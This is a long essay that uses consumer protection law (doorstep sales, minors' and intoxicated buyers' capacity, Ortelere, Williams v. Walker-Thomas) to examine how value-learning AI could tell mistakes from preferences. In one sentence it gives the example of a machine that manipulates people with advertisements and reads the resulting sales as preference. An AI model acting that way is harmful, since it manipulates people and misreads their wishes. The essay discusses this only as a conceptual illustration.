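# Consumer protection law as a record of which choices count as mistakes

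## The problem of telling mistakes from preferences

Consumer protection law governs dealings between businesses and people who buy for themselves or their households. Much of it requires sellers to disclose certain facts and forbids them to lie. Some rules go further and let a buyer undo a purchase she agreed to, or prohibit anyone from selling her what she wants to buy. Legislators and judges who adopt such rules often assume that some people's choices do not reflect what those people want. AI researchers face the same issue when they build a value learner, an AI system designed to infer what people want from what they do or say. If people make mistakes, a system that treats every choice as a preference will learn those mistakes as preferences too.

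In 1971 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, held hearings on doorstep selling before it gave buyers three days to cancel. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, quotes a statement by Kenan Heise, who edited a column at the newspaper *Chicago Today*. Heise said that if you ask a housewife whether she wants to spend $450 on pots and pans, she will ask whether you are out of your head. The salesman instead talks about a few dollars a week. He offers membership of an organisation that will let her buy everything from diapers to a car at wholesale prices, and he keeps up the pressure until she would be relieved to get rid of him. By then he has made the sale. Heise was describing a typical case and named no actual buyer, but his description raises the question of whether she wanted the pans or gave in to the pressure.

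Either answer can be defended. She is an adult and she signed, and the British committee that suggested an early cooling-off law found it "not inherently attractive" to deny responsible adults a bargain on the spot. But a witness from a Washington consumer council told the Commission that guilt leads some people to buy "knowing full well" that they do not want the goods. Heise's own description also suggests a third possibility. She may have wanted the salesman out of her living room and signed the contract to make him leave, in which case she got what she wanted.

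One might expect that watching her for longer would settle the matter. It would not, and the reason is a piece of mathematics.

### Planners and reward functions

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use three mathematical objects to describe a person. A policy, π, gives the action she takes in every situation she could be in. A reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a number, here between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is the process, rational or flawed, that turns what she wants into what she does, so p(R) = π. Any pair (p, R) that yields her actual policy is a decomposition of that policy, and a value learner has to find the right decomposition.

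Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's job as easy as they can by giving it the whole policy. In Heise's example, that policy would specify that the woman refuses when someone asks her cold, that she signs after an hour with the salesman, and what she would have done with a ruder salesman or in a month when money was short. The learner could then predict her perfectly, and observing her further would add no information.

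Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. So behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Whether she wants the pans, hates them or cares only about the weather, some planner makes that preference consistent with everything she does.

The same point holds for a learner that works with probabilities. To say how likely her behaviour is, given some reward function, it must add up over all the planners she might have:

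P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last factor is how probable each planner was to begin with. The sum cannot be calculated without these probabilities, and behaviour alone does not determine them.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves a person's choices unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two reward functions may also predict the same choices in one setting but different choices in another, and observing the person in more settings resolves this. But no amount of observation resolves the ambiguity between planner and reward.

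The table applies this to the pots and pans. Each row fits the same behaviour, including the refusal when someone asks her cold.

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | Was signing a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted them | The pans, on weekly payments, with the membership | Soundly | No |
| She gave way | To keep the $450 | Soundly, except under pressure | Yes |
| She bought peace | An end to the visit, more than the money | Soundly | No |
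| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Acts as she does whatever she wants | No |
| Greedy planner | At each moment, to do exactly what she does | Takes the best action of the moment | No |
| Anti-greedy planner | At each moment, to avoid exactly what she does | Takes the worst action of the moment | Yes, like all her choices |
| "She gave way", reversed | To be rid of the $450 | Badly, except under pressure | No |

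Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy rows degenerate, and nobody would offer any of them as an account of a human being. In the indifferent row, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner alone determines the policy. In the greedy row, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, so a planner that just picks the action with the highest reward reproduces the policy. The anti-greedy row negates the reward function and has the planner pick the action with the lowest reward.

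The last row is more troubling, because anyone can build a similar one from a sensible account. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Whatever the true account of the woman is, there is another in which she behaves identically but wants the exact opposite and makes the exact opposite errors.

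Regret measures how much damage a learner could do by acting on the wrong row. It is the best score available under a reward function minus the score that the learner's policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret on some candidate reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy. If that largest regret occurs on a reward function R, then whatever a policy gains on R it loses on the negative of R. Its regrets on the two functions therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst scores on R, which is the largest regret, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

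Suppose a shopping assistant has to keep the woman's order or cancel it, and scores 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. Always keeping the order gives a regret of 0 if she wants the pans and 2 if she does not. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in either case, half the maximum, and no rule can guarantee less while both reward functions remain possible.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

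Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they tend to keep the simple ones. The same habit, called Occam's razor, seems suited to ruling out the implausible rows of the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea with the standard formal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A short instruction is enough to compute the policy from any decomposition, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. But the degenerate pairs need only the policy plus a few symbols ("return this whatever the input", or "give 1 to whatever this does"). They are therefore among the simplest decompositions, and a learner that prefers simplicity will tend to choose them. The mirror image adds only a double negation, so it is about as simple as the original. These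 results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Occam's razor still fails if the measure counts running time as well as length, or if one limits the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone.

The remaining step is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They argue that a decomposition people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the policy, because it contains so much extra information about error. One example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account has to include how strong the effect is, in whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

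A sceptic can reply that the woman's behaviour presumably came from her actual wants and failings, so the shortest program that produces it might include them. Nobody has shown that it does not. Even then, the mirror image would be only a few bits longer. Under the usual conversion of program length into probability, a three-bit difference gives odds of 8 to 1. That is weak evidence about whether someone loves or hates what she bought, and a different programming language could reverse the odds.

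### Normative assumptions

Choosing between two decompositions that predict the same policy requires a normative assumption, a premise about what people want or how they err that observed behaviour alone cannot supply. In a separate post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong explains that such an assumption either makes one decomposition more probable from the start or adds an extra update when certain evidence comes in. He concludes that, because no observation could confirm the assumption, it partly defines the person's true reward function rather than only helping to find it.

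His example is regret. Someone receives either a sword or a phone, and then says that they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. If such statements are true reports, this person values the sword more. One strange reading is still possible, in which the person wants the sword, tries to lie about it, and bungles the lie. Further observations and a preference for simplicity can then make that reading unlikely, so the razor is of some use once an assumption is in place. But people also express or hide regret out of politeness, so the assumption applies only in certain contexts, and specifying them takes a long account.

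People tell mistakes from preferences every day. Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias rather than something people value. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation. The same paper documents limits to this agreement. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them.

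Examining the salesman's conduct instead of the buyer's choice does not settle whether she made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of overriding a person's reward function would cover the salesman if he put the buyer in a situation where her policy scores badly on hers. Their example is a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from the sales that people love the product. But we must already know the buyer's reward function to apply the definition, so it cannot tell us whether she gave in to him. It also has no neutral starting point, so a party who merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her reward function too.

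### What recent work adds

Research since then has made progress largely by assuming more. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any model linking wants to behaviour will ever be free of error, since a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They ask how wrong a model can be before the conclusions drawn from it fail.

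Mistakes are easier to tell from preferences if we assume that they fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to choose well. If the learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the learner by guessing that the most recent action was the best one. But the observer cannot reliably learn how much better that action was or how the other options compare. With a stronger assumption about the form of the learner's errors, the observer can recover more of the learner's reward function. The assumption that mistakes fade suits repeated purchases, such as a coffee every morning, but is not much use for a $450 purchase that a household makes once.

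When a bias is permanent, it is again impossible to tell mistakes from preferences by observing choices alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who picks repeatedly among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. A user with a fixed bias misreads some results. Suppose an option succeeds 30% of the time and she mistakes half of its failures for successes. She will experience a success rate of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, and will act exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 65% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on her actions can distinguish the two users better than guessing, and the classifiers they tried in simulations scored 50%.

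Intervening can help detect a different sort of bias, in which the user discounts bad news about an option because she already believes in it. An observer can force the option to fail repeatedly and see whether she gives up on it, as an unbiased user would. In simulation, sixteen forced failures separated biased from unbiased users well. Biechy and colleagues consider even that far too disruptive for real use, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes. The test can also miss fixed biases altogether.

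Developers train chatbots on human comparisons between answers. They usually assume that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and β measures how reliably people pick the better answer. Developers normally fix β. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) lower it whenever a second AI model judges that the person's choice shows a cognitive bias, so that the comparison counts for less. When they trained on data in which biased choices outnumbered sound ones three to one, the resulting model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with under 2% with a fixed β.

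The normative assumptions behind this large effect came from the answer key and the judge. Probability theory fixes the answers to test questions such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist, but there is no comparable answer key for buying pots and pans. For some biases, the judge preferred the biased answer, and the researchers corrected its direction with 20 labelled examples per bias. This was a small instance of the mirror-image problem, and people's labels resolved it. Where the judge could not recognise a bias, training gained almost nothing.

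Asking people what they want does not settle the matter either. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants conveyed their preferences to an AI model better through choices than through written instructions, because they struggled to put their preferences into words. The gap was widest among participants whose choices departed most from the standard rational pattern. Many participants did not realise which method served them better.

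### Law as a source of assumptions

If a value learner needs assumptions about error that people share, it makes sense to look where people have already written some down. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) explains why law is attractive as a guide for AI systems, an idea that John Nay and others proposed earlier. Legislators make law in public, judges give reasons for their decisions, litigants test its wording in real disputes, and courts and legislatures revise it as conditions change. Company-written specifications for AI models have less of each of these features, though the specifications have been growing.

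Kolt and colleagues are mostly concerned with how AI systems should behave, and they treat obeying the law as the minimum for good conduct. Some of law's merits matter less when it is used as evidence about people's mistakes. Kolt and colleagues praise law for balancing competing interests, but a rule that balances the buyer's interests against those of honest sellers, lenders and taxpayers reflects more than what the buyer wanted. Law's legitimacy does not help much either, because a legislature may have every right to forbid a purchase that the buyer would never regret.

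A choice error is a choice that works against the chooser's own aims. Other people's dislike of a choice does not make it an error, however many of them dislike it and however good their reasons. A keen cook might want $450 pans, though Heise was confident about what "any housewife" would say to them, and buying them would not be an error just because a neighbour thought she was wasting her money. In another, clearer case from the 1971 hearings, a salesman told a widow that her three children were exceptionally bright and described a set of encyclopedias as a "ticket to college". If she bought the set to get them into college and it would not do that, her purchase was an error by her own standard, whatever anyone else thinks of encyclopedias.

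Evidence that a choice was a mistake has to come from the choosers. They might cancel when they have time to think, choose differently once someone corrects a false belief, or stop making the choice after experiencing its results. Treating any of these as evidence of a mistake still requires a normative assumption, roughly that the calmer or better-informed judgement reflects what the person wants. The assumption is modest, and many people would accept it about themselves, but someone who buys a motorcycle in high spirits may reasonably reject it.

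### Some legal vocabulary

Courts generally hold adults to the contracts they sign without asking whether the bargain was wise, so the consumer protection rules discussed here are exceptions.

Some exceptions are statutes, which legislatures enact in fixed words, often leaving an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission to fill in detail by regulation. Others are doctrines that judges have built up case by case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes how this works in common-law countries such as the United States. A judge begins with any statute that applies, then reads precedents, the earlier decisions on similar facts, for the pattern behind them. Where several readings fit, she chooses among them by considerations such as justice or policy, and she gives reasons that later judges can use. A statute typically gives a value learner one rule for a whole class of transactions,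 while a line of cases gives it many particular choices, each with its facts and a reasoned verdict.

Rules also differ in how far the parties can change them. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For instance, if a sales contract does not specify where the seller must deliver, a default rule determines the place. The parties cannot agree to set aside a mandatory rule, so a buyer who signs away a mandatory right still has it.

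Finally, a contract may be void or voidable. A void contract, such as an agreement to commit a crime, has no legal effect from the start, whatever either side now prefers. A voidable contract stands unless the protected party cancels it. If the woman with the pots and pans has three days to cancel, the law leaves her to decide whether her purchase was a mistake. If she cancels, that is some evidence that she had given way. If she keeps the pans, she may have wanted them all along, or she may not have read the form.

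## Capacity rules for minors, mentally impaired and intoxicated people

The woman with the pots and pans had capacity, the legal power to make contracts that bind her. Courts release some people from contracts because they lacked this power, either through who they were or the state they were in when they agreed. The price and the goods matter much less. A capacity rule is therefore close to a general statement about whose choices go wrong, which is the kind of assumption a value learner needs.

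The usual summary of the American rules is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It has no legal force of its own, but judges often adopt its wording. Under section 12, anyone who agrees to a transaction has full capacity unless they belong to one of four groups, defined in sections 13 to 16.

| Section | Whom it protects | Must the other party have had reason to know? |
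|---|---|---|
| 13 | People whose property is under a guardian's control because a court found them mentally ill or impaired | No |
| 14 | Anyone under 18 | No |
| 15, understanding | People whose mental illness or impairment leaves them unable to understand the transaction and its consequences | No, though a court may limit cancellation if the terms were fair and the other party did not know |
| 15, action | People who understand but, because of mental illness or impairment, cannot act reasonably in the transaction | Yes |
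| 16 | People too intoxicated to understand the transaction or to act reasonably in it | Yes |

Section 14 is a status test that depends on one fact about the person, regardless of what she was buying. Sections 15 and 16 contain functional tests, so a court must find out what the person could understand or do at the time.

### The minor's power to cancel

A minor's contract is voidable, which means the minor may hold the adult to it, or cancel it at any time before adulthood and for a reasonable period afterwards, according to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Capacity*. Casebriefs notes that the rule is absolute, so a seller may not offer evidence that a particular minor was capable. In a 1968 Wisconsin case, a man under 21, then the age of majority, misstated his age to a car dealer, bought a car, and later returned it and recovered the price. The dissent attacked the "magical age" of 21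 and argued that a working father needed a car.

Whether a minor needed a purchase matters because minors must pay for necessaries. These were traditionally food, clothing, shelter and medicine, and some courts have added whatever a young person needs to earn a living. In 1970 the North Carolina court ruled against a 19-year-old who tried to avoid paying an employment agency that had found him a job. The exception protects minors, who would suffer if they could not contract for such things, presumably because few people would supply them on credit. It does not imply that minors choose necessaries better than they choose other goods. They owe the reasonable value of the goods instead of the agreed price, so the court does not rely on their judgement of the bargain here either.

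On reaching adulthood, the buyer can make the contract binding by ratifying it, either expressly or by continuing to pay or keeping the goods too long. The law thus lets an older and presumably wiser person review her own earlier choice, and her decision could show that the choice was a mistake by her own standards. Legislators have not always allowed this. An 1874 Act in the Irish Statute Book made minors' loans, and their purchases of anything but necessaries, "absolutely void". Nobody could sue on a promise to pay such a debt, even if the borrower made the promise as an adult.

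A minor's decision to cancel a purchase is only limited evidence that the purchase was a mistake, because in most cases, according to LibreTexts, the minor has to return only what is left of the goods and owes nothing for damage. A boy who loved his pickup truck until he wrecked it would have good reason to cancel. The Tennessee Supreme Court held in such a case in 1992 that the minor would have to pay for the truck if the contract had been fair.

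### Where the age line falls

Lawyers have long admitted that the age line is arbitrary. In the chapter on *Infants* in his old treatise on contracts, Francis Wharton concedes that some people under 21 are far more capable than many people over it. He defends the line anyway, arguing that protecting children requires a limit that courts hold to "inexorably". Nearly all American states lowered the age from 21 to 18 or 19 in the 1970s to match the new voting age, and England had already moved from 21 to 18 under an Act of 1969, as Atkins records. A 19-year-old's purchases went from cancellable to binding, although 19-year-olds had not changed. A value learner that took both the old and new rules as labels would get opposite answers about the same choice.

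At common law, married women generally could not make binding contracts, a disability that legislatures have since removed. The rule came from a doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity with her husband's. One old handbook, *Capacity of Parties*, lists the cause as "merger of capacity", separately from youth and "mental aberration". A system that inferred from the rule that marriage impairs judgement would be wrong.

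Psychologists have tested whether 18 is a sensible place for the line. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, studied 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, among them China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They measured cognitive capacity, which supports calm reasoning, with tests of memory and verbal fluency. For psychosocial maturity, roughly self-restraint in exciting or risky situations, they combined four measures:

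- a questionnaire on resisting pressure from friends
- choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later
- a gambling game in which players should learn to avoid the losing decks
- the time people took to plan before their first move in a puzzle

Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about age 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18. Icenogle and colleagues therefore propose an age threshold of 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and one of 18 or later for all other decisions. Under that scheme, a 17-year-old might be able to commit to a savings plan she had considered for a week but not to one she accepted from a doorstep salesman.

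The evidence for two lines is weaker than the averages suggest. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. In Jordan and Kenya, psychosocial maturity was not significantly related to age. In *Coming of Age* (2018), her dissertation on the same data, Icenogle reports that in some countries self-regulation matured no later than reasoning did. She considers it unclear whether the results should inform policy outside the United States. Staff also tested people individually, in their homes or schools, so the study had to infer behaviour in heated situations from tasks and a questionnaire.

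The scoring also makes a value judgment by treating patience and resistance to peers as signs of maturity. A teenager who takes a smaller reward today scores as less mature, but she may care less about next year than a 30-year-old does. Someone who goes along with friends may value their company more than getting her own way.

Even if we accept the scores, age accounted for only 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. To see roughly what that implies for a line at 18, suppose that scores at each age follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the average 18-year-old's score is the pass mark. The correlation between age and score is 0.3, the square root of 0.09. Ages in the sample had a standard deviation of 5.91 years, so the average score rises by 0.3/5.91, or about 0.05 standard deviations, a year. The spread within one age is √0.91, or about 0.95 standard deviations. On these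 figures, about 46% of 16-year-olds would pass and about 35% of 25-year-olds would fail. Those 16-year-olds could cancel purchases they were mature enough to make, while those 25-year-olds would be bound by purchases they weren't mature enough to make.

These percentages probably overstate the overlap, because short tests are noisy and the sample mixes 11 countries. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index*, a study that followed 141 children through adolescence, found a much closer link, with a correlation of 0.71 between actual age and the age predicted from test scores. That still leaves about half the variation unexplained. The law keeps a fixed age limit mainly because a shopkeeper can check a date of birth in seconds but has no way to check a customer's self-restraint.

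### Intoxication

Older English law gave drunkards no relief. The seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, in a passage that a North Carolina court later quoted, called the drunkard a voluntary demon whose drunkenness made matters worse. Section 16 lets a drunk person void a contract, but only if the other party had reason to know how drunk the person was. One justification for this limit is that drinkers are usually responsible for being drunk, so the loss should not fall on someone to whom they seemed sober.

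Samuel Williston's treatise, in a section called *Drunkards' Bargains Voidable*, suggests that the knowledge requirement seldom matters, because anyone drunk enough to lose their understanding will almost always show it. Williston made an exception for someone who signs an offer while extremely drunk and posts it to a stranger far away. He thought the drinker should be bound if the stranger accepts. Most online shopping resembles this case, because the seller never sees the buyer. A drunken online order will normally stand, while the same order made in a shop might not, even though the buyer's mistake is the same.

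People who are only partly drunk get less protection. They can cancel a contract if the other party got them drunk, if they received too little in return, or if the deal was abnormal for its type. They can't cancel a bargain that a reasonably competent person might have made. They can also lose the right to cancel through what they do once sober. LibreTexts describes Mervin Hyland, who signed a promissory note in an alcoholic stupor and later, while sober, paid interest on it. The court held that he had ratified the debt. His payment is some evidence that he accepted the note on reflection, although he may only have wanted the bank to leave him alone.

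### Unwise decisions and the case of Grace Ortelere

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 contains the best-known functional test. It governs decisions about care, money and other matters for people aged 16 and over. An assessor must presume capacity and must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide. The person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. No one may infer incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition. Under section 1, making an unwise decision is not enough either.

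The Act did not replace the separate test for contracts. McKendrick notes in *Incapacity* that a mentally impaired person can escape a contract only if the other party knew of the incapacity, whereas a minor need not show this. McKendrick attributes such differences to historical accident. In May 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that the Act's test replace the 1870 test for wills and that the minimum age for making a will be lowered from 18 to 16.

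A test of understanding does not cover people who understand what they are doing but cannot stop themselves. The leading case is *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1969. Grace Ortelere had taught in New York City's elementary schools since 1924. In 1964 she had a breakdown, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a psychosis with severe depression. Her husband gave up his job as an electrician to look after her. In February 1965, aged 60, she retired and chose the largest pension available, which paid $5,395 a year for life and nothing after her death. She died less than two months later.

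Under the plan she had chosen in 1958, she would have received $4,494 a year, and if she died early, her husband would have received whatever remained of her $62,165 reserve. At that rate the reserve would have lasted almost 14 years. Changing plans raised her payments by $75 a month but cost her husband nearly the whole reserve.

She clearly understood the scheme. Three days before retiring, she sent the board eight detailed questions, four of them about an option that would have provided for a beneficiary 27 years younger than her. Under the traditional test, her understanding would have ended the case. The majority thought that test rested on nineteenth-century psychology and adopted what later became the action limb of section 15. They noted that the board knew, or should have known, about her illness, and they required a medically classified psychosis. They ordered a new trial but did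 not find that she had lacked capacity.

The best evidence that her choice was a mistake by her own standards is her 1958 decision, made when she was well. But her husband was no longer earning, and by 1965 the couple depended on her pension. Judge Jasen, dissenting, argued that two retired people needed the extra 20% and that she had no warning she would die soon. The psychiatrist testified that she could not make any decision, which is hard to reconcile with her letter. She never had the chance to confirm or cancel the choice herself, and her husband, who stood to inherit, decided for her.

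The majority began by saying that people are free to make choices others find "unwise or foolhardy", but ended by reasoning that her choice was so unwise and foolhardy that psychosis might be the only explanation. This is close to the inference that the English Act restricts. Massachusetts has made that inference explicit. Its Supreme Judicial Court repeated in *Sparrow v. Demonico* (2012) that, for someone with partial understanding, the "controlling consideration" is whether a reasonably competent person might have made the deal. This test compares the choice with what other people would do, so an eccentric with a psychiatric diagnosis could fail it even when she is getting exactly what she wants.

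*Sparrow* also shows how much distress these rules don't cover. Susan Demonico agreed, through her lawyer, to pay her sister $100,000 from the sale of the family home. The trial judge found that during the mediation she had cried, slurred her words and not thought rationally. The Supreme Judicial Court enforced the agreement because she had no medical evidence of incapacity. It requires such evidence partly to guard against invented claims. The decision is little evidence of whether she wanted the settlement. Under the same rule, the woman with the salesman in her living room would also have lost.

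### The challenge from the disability convention

Disability campaigners object to the whole approach. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to give them the support they need to use it. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states must replace substituted decision-making, in which a guardian or court decides for someone, with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the options and the person decides.

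The committee also rejected functional tests, partly because it found that officials apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way. The English test, for example, requires an impairment of the mind or brain, so a man who is too infatuated to weigh anything his friends tell him still counts as having capacity. The committee's other reason was that an assessor cannot accurately judge the inner workings of another mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives this objection some support, because an assessor who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish an inability to weigh information from unusual priorities.

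Several governments never accepted this reading. When Australia ratified the convention in 2008, it declared its understanding that the convention allows substituted decisions as a last resort, with safeguards. Critics also point to people who are unconscious or severely delirious, for whom somebody else must decide. The committee answers that, where nobody can find out what the person wants, the decision should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. This is a better standard, although somebody other than the person still makes the decision.

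Abolishing incapacity would also remove a defence that protects people. In *Hauer v. Union State Bank of Wautoma* (Wisconsin Court of Appeals, 1995), a jury had found that Kathy Hauer was mentally incompetent when she took out a bank loan. The trial court voided the loan, ordered the bank to return her collateral and dismissed its claim for the money it had lent. If she had had full legal capacity and no other defence, she would have owed the debt. Supporters of the committee's view can reply that she should have had another defence, open to anyone a lender treats unfairly, with or without a diagnosis.

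## Unconscionable contracts

Unconscionability is a defence that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair bargain, whatever the age or health of the person who signed it. The leading American case arose from the sale of a stereo.

### Williams and the furniture store

Between 1957 and 1962 Ora Lee Williams bought sheets, beds, a washing machine and other household goods on instalments from Walker-Thomas, a furniture store in Washington. The federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, described the facts in *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). By April 1962 she had reduced her debt to $164, but she then bought a stereo for $514.95, which raised it to $678. She was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government. The store knew her income, which was written on the back of the stereo contract with the name of her social worker. She soon stopped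 paying, and the store sued to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

A clause in the store's printed form made this possible. It split each payment among all her purchases in proportion to what she still owed on each. Every balance therefore shrank by the same fraction, and none reached zero until they all did. Suppose she had paid another $164 after buying the stereo. If the store had put her payments towards the oldest debts first, she would have owned everything except the stereo. Under the clause, she would still have owed about $124 on the older goods, and the store could have taken all of them.

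The local appeals court condemned the store's conduct but found no law against it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, in what is now the best-known case on the subject. It held that a contract is unconscionable if one party lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. To decide whether a buyer had a meaningful choice, a judge considers her bargaining power, her education, and whether the seller buried important terms in fine print. To decide whether the terms are unreasonable, a judge asks whether they are extreme by the business practices of the time and place. The trial court had made no findings on either point, so the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without declaring the contract unconscionable.

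It also leaves open which choice was supposed to be the mistake. Two years later, the law professor Arthur Leff suggested in *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967) that the fault might lie in the clause or in selling an expensive stereo to a woman on welfare. The clause was hardly extreme for its time. Of the 37 jurisdictions with statutes on instalment sales, only one prohibited such clauses, and neighbouring Maryland expressly allowed them. If the fault lay in the sale, the court was discouraging poor people from buying luxuries, which Leff thought no American legislature would dare to do openly.

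A luxury may also be what the buyer wants. Leff was sure the stereo was a frill, but in a footnote he mentions a Mexican slum dweller who bought a combined radio, record player and television on instalments. The man planned to rent it to his neighbours until he had paid for it, then sell it. Williams may have wanted the stereo at its price without wanting to risk losing her children's beds. A value learner would need one label for the purchase and another for the clause that put the beds at risk, but a verdict on the whole contract provides only one.

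There is little evidence about what she understood. Judge Danaher, who dissented, thought she seemed to know "precisely where she stood", and she had signed about fourteen contracts with the store. If mistakes fade with experience, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their model, those contracts are some evidence that her last choice was not a mistake. But the clause mattered only if she stopped paying, so she would have learned nothing about it from years of regular payments.

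### How the bargain was made and what it contained

By the end of 1966, 49 American jurisdictions had adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business dealings. Section 2-302 allows a judge to refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, to strike out a clause or to limit its effect, but it does not define "unconscionable". Leff complained that nobody could tell from the wording whether the fault had to lie in how the parties reached agreement or in the terms themselves. He called misconduct or unfairness in reaching agreement "procedural unconscionability", which resembles fraud or duress, and unfairness in the terms "substantive unconscionability", which resembles illegality.

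Procedural unfairness makes a signature weak evidence of what the buyer wanted, but how weak depends on the kind of unfairness. If she never learned that a clause existed, her signature is almost no evidence that she would accept it. If she knew about the clause but had nowhere else to shop, her signature is good evidence that she preferred the contract to going without. Similarly, a captain whose ship is sinking makes no mistake by agreeing to an extortionate price for rescue. Courts have granted relief both to people who did not know about a term and to people who had no alternative, and the phrase "absence of meaningful choice" covers both.

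Substantive unfairness in a contract's terms is also evidence that the choice to accept them was flawed. In the eighteenth century Lord Hardwicke described a bargain "such as no man in his senses and not under delusion would make". If sane and informed people never accept such terms, then anyone who did must have been confused, deceived or desperate.

The strength of this inference depends on a number that courts rarely know. Suppose that one buyer in twenty misunderstands a harsh clause, and that 90% of those buyers sign. If only 1% of the buyers who understand the clause sign, the share of signers who misunderstood it is

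(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 83%.

If half the buyers who understand the clause sign anyway because they want the credit, the share falls to 9%. The clause is equally harsh in both cases, so a judge who treats harsh terms as a sign of error has to assume that few informed people in the buyer's position would agree to them.

Many American courts use a sliding scale. They require some procedural and some substantive unfairness, but the more there is of one, the less they need of the other. This makes sense if both are evidence that the signature did not reflect the buyer's wishes, since strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of the other. It makes less sense if procedural unfairness is about consent and substantive unfairness is about whether the terms are fair. In practice, courts have given more weight to substance. *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a note in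 the *California Law Review*, finds that California courts have generally avoided calling a contract unconscionable unless its terms were significantly unfair, though recent cases suggest that this is changing.

### Would an informed buyer have agreed?

Richard Epstein, a law professor at Chicago, argued in *Unconscionability: A Critical Reappraisal* (1975) that an informed buyer might well accept the clause in the Williams contract. Furniture and stereos lose much of their value as soon as someone uses them. A buyer who puts down a small deposit therefore owes more than the goods would fetch, and a store that can take back only the latest purchase will lose money if she defaults. The clause lets the store cover that loss by also taking back goods she has nearly paid for. Without it, the store would have to ask for a larger deposit, charge more or turn her away. Epstein would keep the doctrine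 for cases where a court suspects fraud, duress or incompetence that is hard to prove, but he would not let judges strike out terms because they look harsh.

Danaher had similarly argued in his dissent that many people on welfare need credit, and that some stores will take the risk of selling to them if their prices can cover it. Leff made the same point about the old English courts, which protected sailors from their own bargains on the theory that sailors were carefree. He wondered how many sailors could still borrow at a reasonable price after that.

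One reply is that Epstein's argument depends on buyers knowing about the clause. The clause in Williams's contract was in very small print. If hardly anyone reads it, a store that drops it attracts no extra customers, and a store that keeps it doesn't have to pass on the savings. Competition works better on terms that buyers notice, such as price.

Another reply is that a store can resell five-year-old sheets for almost nothing. They are useful as security mainly because a family cannot easily do without them and will go to great lengths to keep them. That pressure may well reduce defaults and make credit cheaper, as Epstein would expect, but a family that defaults anyway loses far more than the store recovers. An informed buyer would have to weigh a slightly lower price against a small chance of losing everything at once, and could reasonably accept or refuse the terms.

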